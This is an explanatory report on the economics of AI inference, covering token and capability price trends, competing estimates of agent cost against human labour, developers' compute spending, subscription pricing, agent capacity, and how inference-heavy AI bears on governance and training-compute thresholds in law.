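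Routing sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. A system can classify each question first, or have the small model answer it and send it to the large model if the answer fails a check. At the October 2026 prices used earlier, a request costs $0.00045 on Haiku 5.5 and $0.009 on Gemini 4 Argon without reasoning tokens. If Haiku answers every question first and 30 per cent are then sent to Argon, the average cost is $0.00315 per question, 65 per cent less than using Argon for all of them. Even if Haiku were free, the saving would be only 70 per cent, because most of the cost comes from the questions sent to Argon.

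The loss of quality depends on the check. If the small model is right on 95 per cent of the answers it keeps and the large one would have been right on 98 per cent, the system loses about two points overall. Routing is also less attractive in the middle of a long session, because the second model can't use the first one's KV cache and has to process the entire history again. For the median request in the coding sessions, that would be 88,000 tokens.

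### Savings that multiply and savings that overlap

Savings multiply when they reduce different factors of the cost, such as the number of tokens and the cost of each token. If using 8-bit numbers cuts the cost of a token 1.9-fold, as in Erdil's estimate, and shorter reasoning halves the number of tokens, an answer costs about 3.8 times less.

The savings from different methods overlap when the methods reduce the same part of the work. Larger batches, lower-precision parameters and speculation all reduce the time spent reading parameters per token, so using one leaves less for the others to save. Speculation and chunked prefill also compete for the same idle arithmetic units. Epoch AI estimates that speculation triples the rate of generating answers but raises total throughput only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't speed up prompt reading.

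A server that reuses the KV cache has little new input to process when 92 per cent of the input is already stored. Chunked prefill and separate chips for reading input then help less, but more arithmetic capacity is free for speculative decoding.

Methods that save tokens also overlap with each other, because most of their savings come from easy questions. Suppose 70 per cent of questions need 1,000 tokens and the rest need 10,000, but the model uses 10,000 on every question.

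| Change | Average cost, in large-model tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1× |
| Budgets set by difficulty | 3,700 | 2.7× |
| Easy questions to a model 20 times cheaper | 3,350 | 3.0× |
| Both | 3,035 | 3.3× |

If the two savings multiplied, the last row would show an 8.1-fold saving. Once easy questions cost almost nothing to answer, only cheaper answers to the hard ones can reduce the total cost much further.

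The best combination also depends on how fast the answers must arrive. Tumkur and colleagues simulated 36 combinations of techniques for their 7-billion-parameter model, using their measurements to calibrate the simulation. The cheapest combination that preserved accuracy ran on an A100 and cost $0.106 per million tokens. The best combination under a tight limit on delay ran on an H100 and cost $4.62, about 44 times as much.

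## The cost of a task over time and against human work

Cheaper tokens do not always mean cheaper work. Newer models take on harder jobs and often generate far more tokens on each one, so a customer's bill can grow while every token gets cheaper. Claims that AI is getting cheaper or dearer often concern different prices:

- The token price is what a provider charges for a million tokens.
- The fixed-capability price is what it costs, at a given date, to reach one unchanging level of performance.
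- The frontier cost is what the best model of the day costs on the hardest tasks it can do.

The price per token can rise while the price of reaching a fixed capability falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached that score with about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the total cost fell about threefold. Because the number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

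### What providers charge for a token

Token prices have fallen greatly over several years. In the dataset of *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price dropped from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But input prices in the same dataset range from $0.01 to $150, and the median depends on which models are on sale. If developers release many small models, the median falls even if nobody cuts a price.

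Individual models rarely get much cheaper. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, most of them from archived web pages. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of models that stayed on sale fell by about 7 per cent a year, while the average posted price of the models for which Zhu had benchmark scores rose by about as much. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that the price of a closed-weight model changed in fewer than one month in twenty on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers.

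Even so, the price customers pay per token fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports two indexes that track actual spending. Silicon Data's index fell 54 per cent, from a peak of $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 by late October. An index from Ramp, which manages corporate spending, covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and it fell 48 per cent from its February peak of $1.22.

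These indexes divide spending by tokens, so they fall when customers change what they buy. Phillips's sources attribute part of the fall to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and part to a shift to cheaper open-weight models and the spread of agents, which reread cached text. Caching alone can have a very large effect. Suppose a provider charges $2 per million tokens for new input and a tenth of that for cached input. If a customer moves from single questions to long coding sessions in which 92 per cent of the input is cached, the average price of input drops from $2 to $0.34, even though the provider has not changed its prices and the customer may be spending more than before.

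According to Ramp's figures, businesses' total spending on tokens was flat for two months in a row while their token use kept growing, which had not happened before.

### The price of an unchanging level of performance

The price of a fixed capability depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as what each token costs. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They fitted a line to the logarithm of that cost, controlling for the score and using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025.

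| Test | Annual fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× |
| AIME (competition maths) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× |

The interval for SWE-bench includes no improvement at all, because the sample has only 13 data points.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall came from better methods. They used open-weight models because competition should keep their prices near the cost of the hardware. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Chips of equal performance got about 30 per cent cheaper each year, which explains a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of about 3.2 came from better models and software. On AIME, the cost fell 2.5 times as fast when the sample included closed models, a difference the researchers attribute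 largely to shrinking profit margins.

A later estimate from Epoch AI shows a faster fall in cost. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of maths, science and games. The cost fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16 to 19-fold a year on maths and 7 to 10-fold on games. An OpenAI model from January 2025 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

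The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye found that the cost falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar spread on GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

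### Why the estimates differ so much

Zhu also calculated the price of a fixed capability per token rather than per task, and found a far smaller fall. He combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale and estimated that the price of a token at a given point on it fell by about 40 per cent a year, with an interval from 10 to 59 per cent. An earlier version of the paper gave 52 per cent, and 10 per cent for models that stayed on sale. Zhu has since dropped the last month of data, August 2026, because its prices came from a live feed instead of archived pages, and the change of source had appeared in the index as a fall in prices.

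A 40 per cent fall is a factor of 1.7, compared with Roodman and Bye's factor of 13. Much of the gap arises because the methods average over different things. Suppose a model does a job for $10, and then a new model comes out that does it equally well for $1 while the old one stays on sale.

- An index that follows each model's own price records no change.
- An index that averages over the models on sale at that quality records a fall from $10 to $3.16 (the geometric mean), a factor of 3.2.
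- An index of the cheapest route records a factor of 10.

All of these measures correctly describe the same market. The cheapest route matters most to a buyer willing to switch, while the average better reflects the market as a whole, including the old models that some customers still use. Zhu's data give some indication of how much usage matters. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell 7-fold over a year when every model counted equally and about 21-fold when models were weighted by token usage.

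| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, models that stayed on sale | The model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07× |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Capability, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |
| Zhang and colleagues | Capability, per token | 2024 to 2026 | about 3.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score, per test run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 10× |
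| Roodman and Bye | Test score, cheapest route | since 2023 | 13× |
| Epoch AI's earlier study | Test score, per token | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9× to 900× |

The last row comes from work by Cottier and colleagues, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Gundlach and colleagues say their rate is lower because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, leave out 2023 (when prices may have fallen unusually fast), and have almost ten times as many models per test. Epoch AI now treats its older figures as weak evidence, partly because they ignore reasoning models and partly because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on a known test.

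Benchmark contamination is a problem for every row except the first. If newer models have seen some of the test questions in training, they look more capable than they are, and the price of capability seems to fall faster than it does. Zhu tested this by removing six benchmarks on which models from different years behaved suspiciously. The ranking of the models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but under one of his statistical methods the annual fall in price went from 53 to 30 per cent. The price index is more sensitive to contamination because it depends on how far apart the models are as well as on their order.

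The measured rate of decline also depends on the period studied, and starting a month later or stopping a few months earlier changes it noticeably. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when his data first include models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. Zhu advises against using his rate to forecast.

Zhu could not tell whether the price of a completed task had fallen, because he had only one measurement of each model's token use, from summer 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest choice in Epoch AI's data. His data neither support nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

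For most purposes, the five- to tenfold annual fall in price that Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 is a sensible middle value. At those rates, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 to $2,000 two years later. Epoch AI warns that models may need a minimum number of parameters to work well as agents, however much a developer distils into them, and that prices would fall more slowly as cheap models approach that size. It also warns that heavily distilled models are more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which are used to measure these price falls.

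As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out, part of the fall in the cost of a task comes from overtraining and distillation, which the developer has paid for before release, and prices don't show how large that part is.

### What the best model costs

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model of the day on each of their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even if inference gets cheaper. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but the next point on a test takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much. The trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models per test.

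Higher spending explains more of the progress on some tests than on others. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, and the best models under a fixed cost limit had stopped improving. A cost limit made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench. A model that cost $0.10 to run on AIME did about as well as a $1 model did three months earlier. They suspect that RL, which does not directly raise the cost of an answer, contributed more to progress on these two tests.

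Whether AI is becoming expensive compared with people depends on its cost relative to the amount of human work it replaces. A rising cost for a record score on a test doesn't measure this, because the test has the same questions every year.

### Ord's hourly cost

Ord proposed an hourly rate for AI in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He takes the cost of a task at a model's time horizon, here the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, and divides it by that length. If a two-hour task costs $20, the rate is $10 an hour, however long the computer takes.

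How fast cost rises with task length matters because both time horizons and the computation used to reach them have grown exponentially since GPT-2 in 2019. By Ord's figures, over seven years the number of parameters in models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. If the cost of the longest tasks rises faster than their length, the newest capabilities become less and less practical, and the trend in time horizons, like a trend in Formula 1 cars, shows peak performance rather than performance at an ordinary price.

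METR, which produces the time horizons, could not simply give Ord its spending figures, because it runs each model until performance stops improving and often well beyond. It may therefore spend just enough on one model and many times more than necessary on another. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the money allowed per task. The chart plots cost horizontally and task length vertically, both on logarithmic scales.

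On such a chart, every line with a slope of one joins points with the same hourly cost, because doubling both the spending and the task length leaves the rate unchanged. Lines further to the left represent lower hourly costs. Ord slid a line from the left until it touched a model's curve. He calls the point of contact the sweet spot, because the model's hourly cost is lowest there. Up to the sweet spot, each extra dollar buys more task length than the last, and beyond it each buys less. He also marked a saturation point, where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. From there, spending 10 per cent more extends the time horizon by only 1 per cent.

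| | Cheapest hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at 1.5 hours |
| Software engineer | $120 | about $120 |

Hourly costs rise steeply towards the end of each curve. GPT-5's figures imply a cost of about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. At $350 an hour, o3 costs almost three times as much as the engineer and still fails half the time. Across the models in the chart, longer time horizons tended to come with higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

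Ord acknowledged that the chart has few models, that the choice of a tenth is arbitrary, and that he did not plot the rates against release dates. METR had also estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an especially expensive model. Ord suspected that the true costs of o3 and GPT-5 were several times lower, and those two models account for much of the upward trend.

### A budget is not a cost

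A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual attempts and reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated the inference cost of each successful attempt from its token count and OpenRouter prices, then divided this by METR's estimate of what a person would cost on the same task. For each model, it took the median ratio across successful attempts on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's time horizon. For current frontier models, the median was roughly 3 per cent, or $3.60 for each hour of work by a person paid $120 an hour. The ratio did not increase as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

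The two methods disagree because Ord's divides a spending limit by a time horizon, and the two numbers relate to tasks of different lengths. A time horizon comes from a curve fitted to a model's results on tasks of every length, so solving a few eight-hour tasks lengthens it, even if it is still well under two hours. To reach its full time horizon, the model therefore needs a spending limit high enough for the eight-hour tasks.

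Suppose a model costs $2 for every hour of human work it replaces. A 1.6-hour task then costs $3.20, and an eight-hour task costs $16. If the model's time horizon is 1.6 hours, but that estimate depends on a few successes on eight-hour tasks, the spending limit per task has to be $16. Dividing $16 by 1.6 hours gives $10 an hour, five times the true rate.

The distortion was larger in the real data. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its time horizon reached that range only with a spending limit of more than $10 per task. Above $10, nearly all further growth in the time horizon came from tasks of four to sixteen hours. Across all the models, the critic calculated that Ord's method gave rates 9 to 64 times higher than the median cost of a successful task near the time horizon. Because this error varies so much between models, it can also create or hide a trend.

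The critic then asked how fast AI would have progressed if companies refused to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost. One fitted curve gave the chance that a model solves a task of a given length, and another the chance that a solution stays under the spending limit. The affordable time horizon is the longest task for which the product of these two chances is at least 50%. Since 2024 it has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost. For an engineer who costs $120 an hour, the lowest limit is $3.75 an hour. The doubling time was about the same with no limit.

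### What successful attempts leave out

The 3 per cent figure covers only the tasks that the model solved. Suppose a model solves 50 out of 100 two-hour tasks for about $7 each. The median cost of the solved tasks would be $7 whether the other 50 would cost $70 each, cost $7,000 each or be impossible at any price. At any length, a model is likely to succeed on the tasks that need the fewest tokens, so the ratio is low partly because the difficult tasks are missing. The critic acknowledges this selection effect, which also explains the odd result that longer successful tasks had lower cost ratios than shorter ones.

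Selection distorts the level of the ratios more than their trend. By definition, every model solves about half the tasks at its time horizon, so selection is about equally strict for old and new models. The critic also repeated the analysis on tasks short enough for each model to solve 80 per cent of them. The ratios stayed below 1 with no upward trend, although o1 and its preview version were notably more expensive in this analysis.

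A company also pays for failed attempts. Including them raised the median ratio for o1 and o3, whose failed attempts are expensive, but changed it little for most other models. The GPT-5 figures give a rough upper bound of about $11.29 per success, if half of all attempts fail and every failure uses up a $10 limit. For a task that takes a person an hour and a half, that is 6 per cent of the engineer's $180. Failures therefore can't bring the cost of such tasks near human cost, as long as someone can tell which attempts failed. Checking for failures may cost more than the inference, since a quarter of an hour of the engineer's time to review the result costs $30, or 17 per cent of the human cost. The cost ratio doesn't include this work because METR's tasks come with their own scoring.

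Other errors make the estimate too high. METR's records give only a total number of tokens for most attempts, and the critic priced each token at the simple average of the input and output prices, but agents read far more than they write. In the median request of SemiAnalysis' coding sessions, input tokens outnumbered output tokens by more than 200 to one. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the simple average is $6 per million, but that mixture costs about $2.04 even without caching. The critic compared the method with the few attempts for which METR had exact costs and considered it a reasonable approximation. The models were also not trying to save money, so a company that cared about cost could probably have got the same work done for less.

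The trend under a spending limit has its own selection effect. The tightest limits exclude some models, so the doubling time comes from fewer, cheaper models. The trend does show that cheap models have improved as quickly as the rest, which is what a buyer needs to know, but the estimate at the 1/32 limit is less certain than the one with no limit. The sample will also run out of long tasks. According to Globaia, METR measured a time horizon of roughly 17 hours in April 2026 and warns that values above 16 hours are less reliable.

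AISI's results on hacking tasks suggest that Ord and the critic both measured real effects. The fewest tokens needed to solve a task grew no faster than human time, which would keep the cost ratio flat or lower it. But the token limit needed for 80 per cent reliability, per hour of human work, almost tripled between 2-hour and 14-hour tasks. The tokens a company must budget for reliable work thus grow faster than the work does, as in Ord's curves, while the typical successful run costs no more per hour of human work on longer tasks, as the critic found. Which measure is closer to the actual bill depends on how often an agent uses its whole token limit.

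The reply has better evidence than Ord on the original question of whether frontier AI is becoming unaffordable. It covers more and newer models, and it measures money spent on tasks that a model solved. Its 3 per cent figure is too low as an average for all the work a company might give an agent, but even if the true average were ten times higher, inference would still cost much less than wages.

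### Newer models and how long a capability stays expensive

The ratio of agent cost to human cost was much higher in individual projects from 2026 than in METR's tasks. In the supervision project that Anthropic gave to both people and Claude agents, the two researchers' week would have cost $9,600 at $120 an hour and 40 hours each. The agents cost $18,000, nearly twice as much, and made about four times as much progress. The comparison favors the people if the last part of the gap is harder to close than the first, but it also favors the agents because it leaves out the staff who chose the problem and wrote the scoring.

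GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run of ARC-AGI-3 cost about $315 a game. A person paid $120 an hour would cost less on any game they could finish in under about 2.6 hours. Compared with people, models tend to look expensive on tasks that people pick up quickly and cheap on tasks that take people a long time, such as writing large amounts of code, so one cost ratio can't describe all tasks.

Even when a new capability costs more than a person at first, the falling price of that capability limits how long this lasts. Epoch AI notes that every model in Ord's chart was among the best available when it came out, so his figures show the price of a capability when it was new. The table shows how long his highest rate, $350 an hour for o3, would take to fall to the engineer's $120, assuming that rate is accurate.

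| Annual fall in the price of a fixed capability | Time to reach $120 an hour |
|---|---|
| 1.7× (Zhu) | 25 months |
| 5× (Epoch AI, low end) | 8 months |
| 10× (Epoch AI, high end) | 6 months |
| 75× (Roodman and Bye, for a newly reached level) | 3 months |

A delay of a few months matters little to most employers, but two years would matter a good deal, particularly if time horizons keep doubling every few months. Roodman and Bye's rate for new capabilities is closest to this case, but it comes from exam questions and games of skill. A small distilled model that matches o3 on such tests may not match it on a task that takes a person an hour and a half, in which case the price of that task would fall more slowly.

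## What the trade-off means for companies that deploy models

AI developers do research, train models and serve customers on the same pool of chips, so compute used to serve customers can't be used to build the next model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers used at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Division of compute in 2025 |
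|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | About half research and training, half inference |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Not published |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Mostly research and training |

Google's figure is the least certain because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and businesses such as advertising. The statement about Anthropic comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which puts 2025 cloud spending at $6.8 billion for Anthropic and $16.3 billion for OpenAI.

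OpenAI has moved towards inference. In 2024 it reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, so inference was a little under a third of the total. Epoch AI also found that the final training runs that produce released models were a small share of the research and training budget at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments made up much of the rest.

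If experiments count as training, OpenAI's spending is evenly split, which fits the argument that a developer should spend similar amounts on training and inference. Counting them is reasonable because a developer pays for an experiment once and every later answer can benefit. If only final training runs count, OpenAI spends far more on inference.

Anthropic's compute bill has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The table uses figures from Anthropic's filings for its planned stock market listing, as reported by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). The first-quarter figures were calculated by subtraction.

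| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute commitments, which were much more expensive than its multi-year contracts. The company blamed them for most of its $567 million operating loss, although a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations was larger than the loss. Epoch AI had argued that compute bought later tends to be cheaper, which favours inference over training, but this does not hold when demand exceeds supply. Anthropic has now committed about $895 billion in future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure, and will bear the cost if demand falls short.

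### Heavy users on a flat subscription

A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but each user adds to the cost of inference. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, subscribers pay $240 a year, and the average subscriber uses $96 of inference. With 10 million subscribers, training costs $100 per subscriber and the company keeps $44 from each. With 100 million, training costs $10 per subscriber and it keeps $134. If longer reasoning triples the inference cost to $288, the company loses $48 on each subscriber even before training costs, and adding subscribers increases the loss.

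Another problem is that people use these products very unequally, which average figures don't show. Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month. Ninety of them use $5 of compute and ten use $200. The provider takes in $2,000 and spends $2,450, even though it makes money on 90 of the subscribers. Raising the price to $25 would just cover the cost if everyone stayed, but light users have the most reason to leave. If 20 of them cancel, the provider loses $350 a month.

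A cap solves this more directly. If the provider stops heavy users at $60 of compute, its costs fall to $1,050 and it keeps $950. Providers usually combine caps with more expensive tiers. In 2025 Anthropic sold Claude subscriptions at $20 a month, $100 for five times the usage and $200 for twenty times. The top tier cost half as much per unit of usage as the others, so Anthropic relied on subscribers leaving part of their allowance unused. OpenAI's $200 plan lost money early that year because its subscribers used too much of their allowance.

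Companies that charge by the token pass the cost of reasoning on to the customer. For example, adding 10,000 reasoning tokens to the short request priced earlier makes it about 12 times as expensive on Gemini 4 Argon. Effort levels, such as the six on GPT-6 Astra, let the customer choose roughly how much reasoning to buy, although Astra's highest setting cost less than its lowest on ARC-AGI-3.

Even with these controls, inference takes a large share of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent about $4 billion on inference compute, leaving about a third for everything else, including research.

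Some employers now budget more for tokens than a flat consumer plan could cover. According to reports cited by Epoch AI, Apple allows some software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, or $75,000 over 250 working days. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, about 700 million each. At $1 per million tokens, roughly the average price in late October 2026, that would cost about $700 per employee.

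### Bills that rise while tokens get cheaper

The cost of a workflow depends on how many times the model reads its own history as well as on the price of a token. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a chat with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer costs $0.009. An agent that handles the same request in 40 steps might start with 5,000 tokens of instructions and files, write 500 tokens at each step, and add 2,000 tokens to its history each time, including the 500 it wrote. It would read 1.76 million tokens and write 20,000 in total, at a cost of $3.72.

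| Task | Tokens | Cost | Cost if every price falls 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2,500 | $0.009 | $0.0009 |
| Agent, no caching | 1.78 million | $3.72 | $0.37 |
| Agent, cached input at a tenth of the price | 1.78 million | $0.70 | $0.07 |

With caching, the agent's job costs 78 times as much as the chat, although the average price drops from $3.60 to $0.39 per million tokens. A company that replaced its chats with agents would pay about a ninth as much per token, even if no prices were cut. If every price then fell by 90 per cent, each job would still cost nearly eight times as much as the original chat.

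The consultancy Gartner expects this pattern to continue. *AI inference costs set to soar* (Davison, 2026) reports Gartner's August forecast that the inference cost of an agentic workflow will grow more than fivefold through 2028. Gartner also estimates that sending a task to a reasoning agent costs a provider at least five times as much as a basic chat, a modest multiple compared with the worked example. The forecast is harder to assess, because it depends on what companies will choose to run. If the price of a fixed capability falls 1.7-fold a year, as Zhu estimates, workflows would have to use about 18 times as much inference of constant quality by the end of 2028 for the forecast to hold. If the price falls fivefold a year, they would have to use more than 200 times as much. At either rate, a company that keeps its workflow unchanged should expect its bill to fall.

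So far usage has mostly outgrown the price cuts. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that total spending was climbing in April even as compute costs fell sharply. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, yet revenue grew by $5.4 billion. But spending doesn't always grow with usage, as the two flat months in Ramp's figures showed.

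### How many agents the chips can run

According to Data Insights, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Long agent sessions depend heavily on memory, which has improved more than arithmetic in newer chips.

Demand may be growing faster than the capacity to meet it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a fixed model was growing about 3.4-fold. It expected a shortage to raise the price of the best models while most people moved to smaller ones. By autumn the shortage had raised developers' costs more visibly than customers' prices. Anthropic was paying extra for chips, but the average price customers paid per token had roughly halved, partly because they were reusing more cached text.

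Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate how many agents the hardware could support. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models. An agent running all year would work more than four times the hours of a full-time employee, so 33 million agents would work as many hours as about 145 million full-time employees.

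Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the upper bound is nearly 2 billion agents if they run on cheap models. The same chips can therefore support more than ten times as many agents if each one needs less inference. Hardware sets these limits, and delays in building data centres could lower them. The estimates also assume there is useful work for the agents to do.

### If every gain has to be paid for again at each use

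Ord's essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what follows if pretraining stalls and most new capability comes from extra inference at deployment.

The first consequence is that companies can run fewer copies of a model. After training a model, a developer can run it on the same chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2024 that these would be enough for "millions" of copies. If a new capability takes 100 times as much inference compute, the chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, so the model has much less effect on the world in its first weeks. The estimate above of 33 to 171 million agents would fall to 0.3 to 1.7 million.

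Access would also be more expensive. Ord thinks the first systems able to do a job as well as a person might cost more than the person. Researchers could then study these systems, and governments could see demonstrations, before companies had a commercial reason to deploy them widely. Richer users would get better answers. Ord writes that people had become used to paying a dollar a day for the same quality of assistant as everyone else, but that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference. Apple's $300 a day for some engineers is much higher.

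Stolen weights would be worth less if each task took more inference, because the thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. If a model costs $100 million to train and $10 million to run at the scale the thief wants, stealing it saves 91 per cent of the total. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, running the model costs $1 billion and theft saves 9 per cent. Ord expects open-weight models to become less useful and less dangerous for the same reason. But the argument is weaker for an attacker with a few valuable targets, who can afford a lot of inference on each one.

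Ord also expects a shift towards inference to give smaller developers better chances, since high training costs and cheap copies favour a handful of large companies. But Anthropic's third quarter suggests that inference also has economies of scale, because companies that can sign multi-year contracts get cheaper compute. Inference can also run in many smaller data centres, which would make it harder for governments to find frontier developers by looking for the largest sites.

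Events since early 2025 have not closely matched this scenario. Progress in pretraining has resumed, and the inference for a successful attempt at one of METR's tasks typically costs a small fraction of what a person would be paid to do it. Customers have moved towards open-weight models. The best of these on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

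### Laws that count training compute

Some laws use training compute to identify powerful models, but extra inference can make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that matches one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times the inference compute. The measured exchange rates between training and inference compute make this possible but not certain. Even a 100,000-fold increase in inference would be affordable if it were limited to a small share of tasks. The main obstacle in early 2025 was that most techniques stopped helping well before that point.

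The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its 10^25 threshold to cumulative training compute. Under its recitals, this includes all compute meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 and counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The American executive order that Ord cites also had a threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before Ord's essay appeared.

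Both laws therefore include RL, even though much of its compute goes to generating text. Neither counts the inference that customers buy after release. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Counting inference directly would be harder still, because the same model would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

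Better training methods may be the larger problem for a 10^26 threshold. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that to train. If he counts compute the way California does, those models fall below the threshold no matter how little inference their users buy.

### Inference inside the laboratory

Most of these consequences reverse if developers use the extra inference before release to train the model through RL or distillation. The model then keeps the gains but takes little compute to run, so the developer can deploy many copies at once, and the weights are well worth stealing. The legal thresholds for training compute also work better, because this inference counts toward them.

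Ord finds this case harder to judge. Inference-heavy models could write and filter training text, which would only let developers keep scaling up pretraining. Repeated amplification and distillation could instead produce a form of self-improvement. The high price of a new capability would matter less then, because a developer can justify running a few very expensive copies if they speed up its research.

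Developers already use agents this way. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued the agents' work at the prices customers pay. Monthly doubling can't last, since it would multiply spending 64-fold in half a year. The agents' inference appears to fall outside both laws, because an agent that designs experiments isn't training a model.

### How long the effects last

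The obvious objection to Ord is that inference gets cheaper quickly. If the price of a fixed capability falls five- to tenfold a year, a task that uses a hundred times more inference will return to its original cost in two to three years. A stolen or open model that was too expensive to run would become affordable over the same period. At Zhu's rate of 1.7-fold a year, the same fall in price would take almost nine years.

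The objection is strong for any one capability but weaker for the frontier, because each new system could again need far more inference than the last, which would restart the delay. A two-year delay would also help a government that used it to prepare.

Cheaper inference widens the gap in laws that rely on training-compute thresholds, because more people can afford to run a model that falls below the threshold with 10,000 times the usual inference compute.
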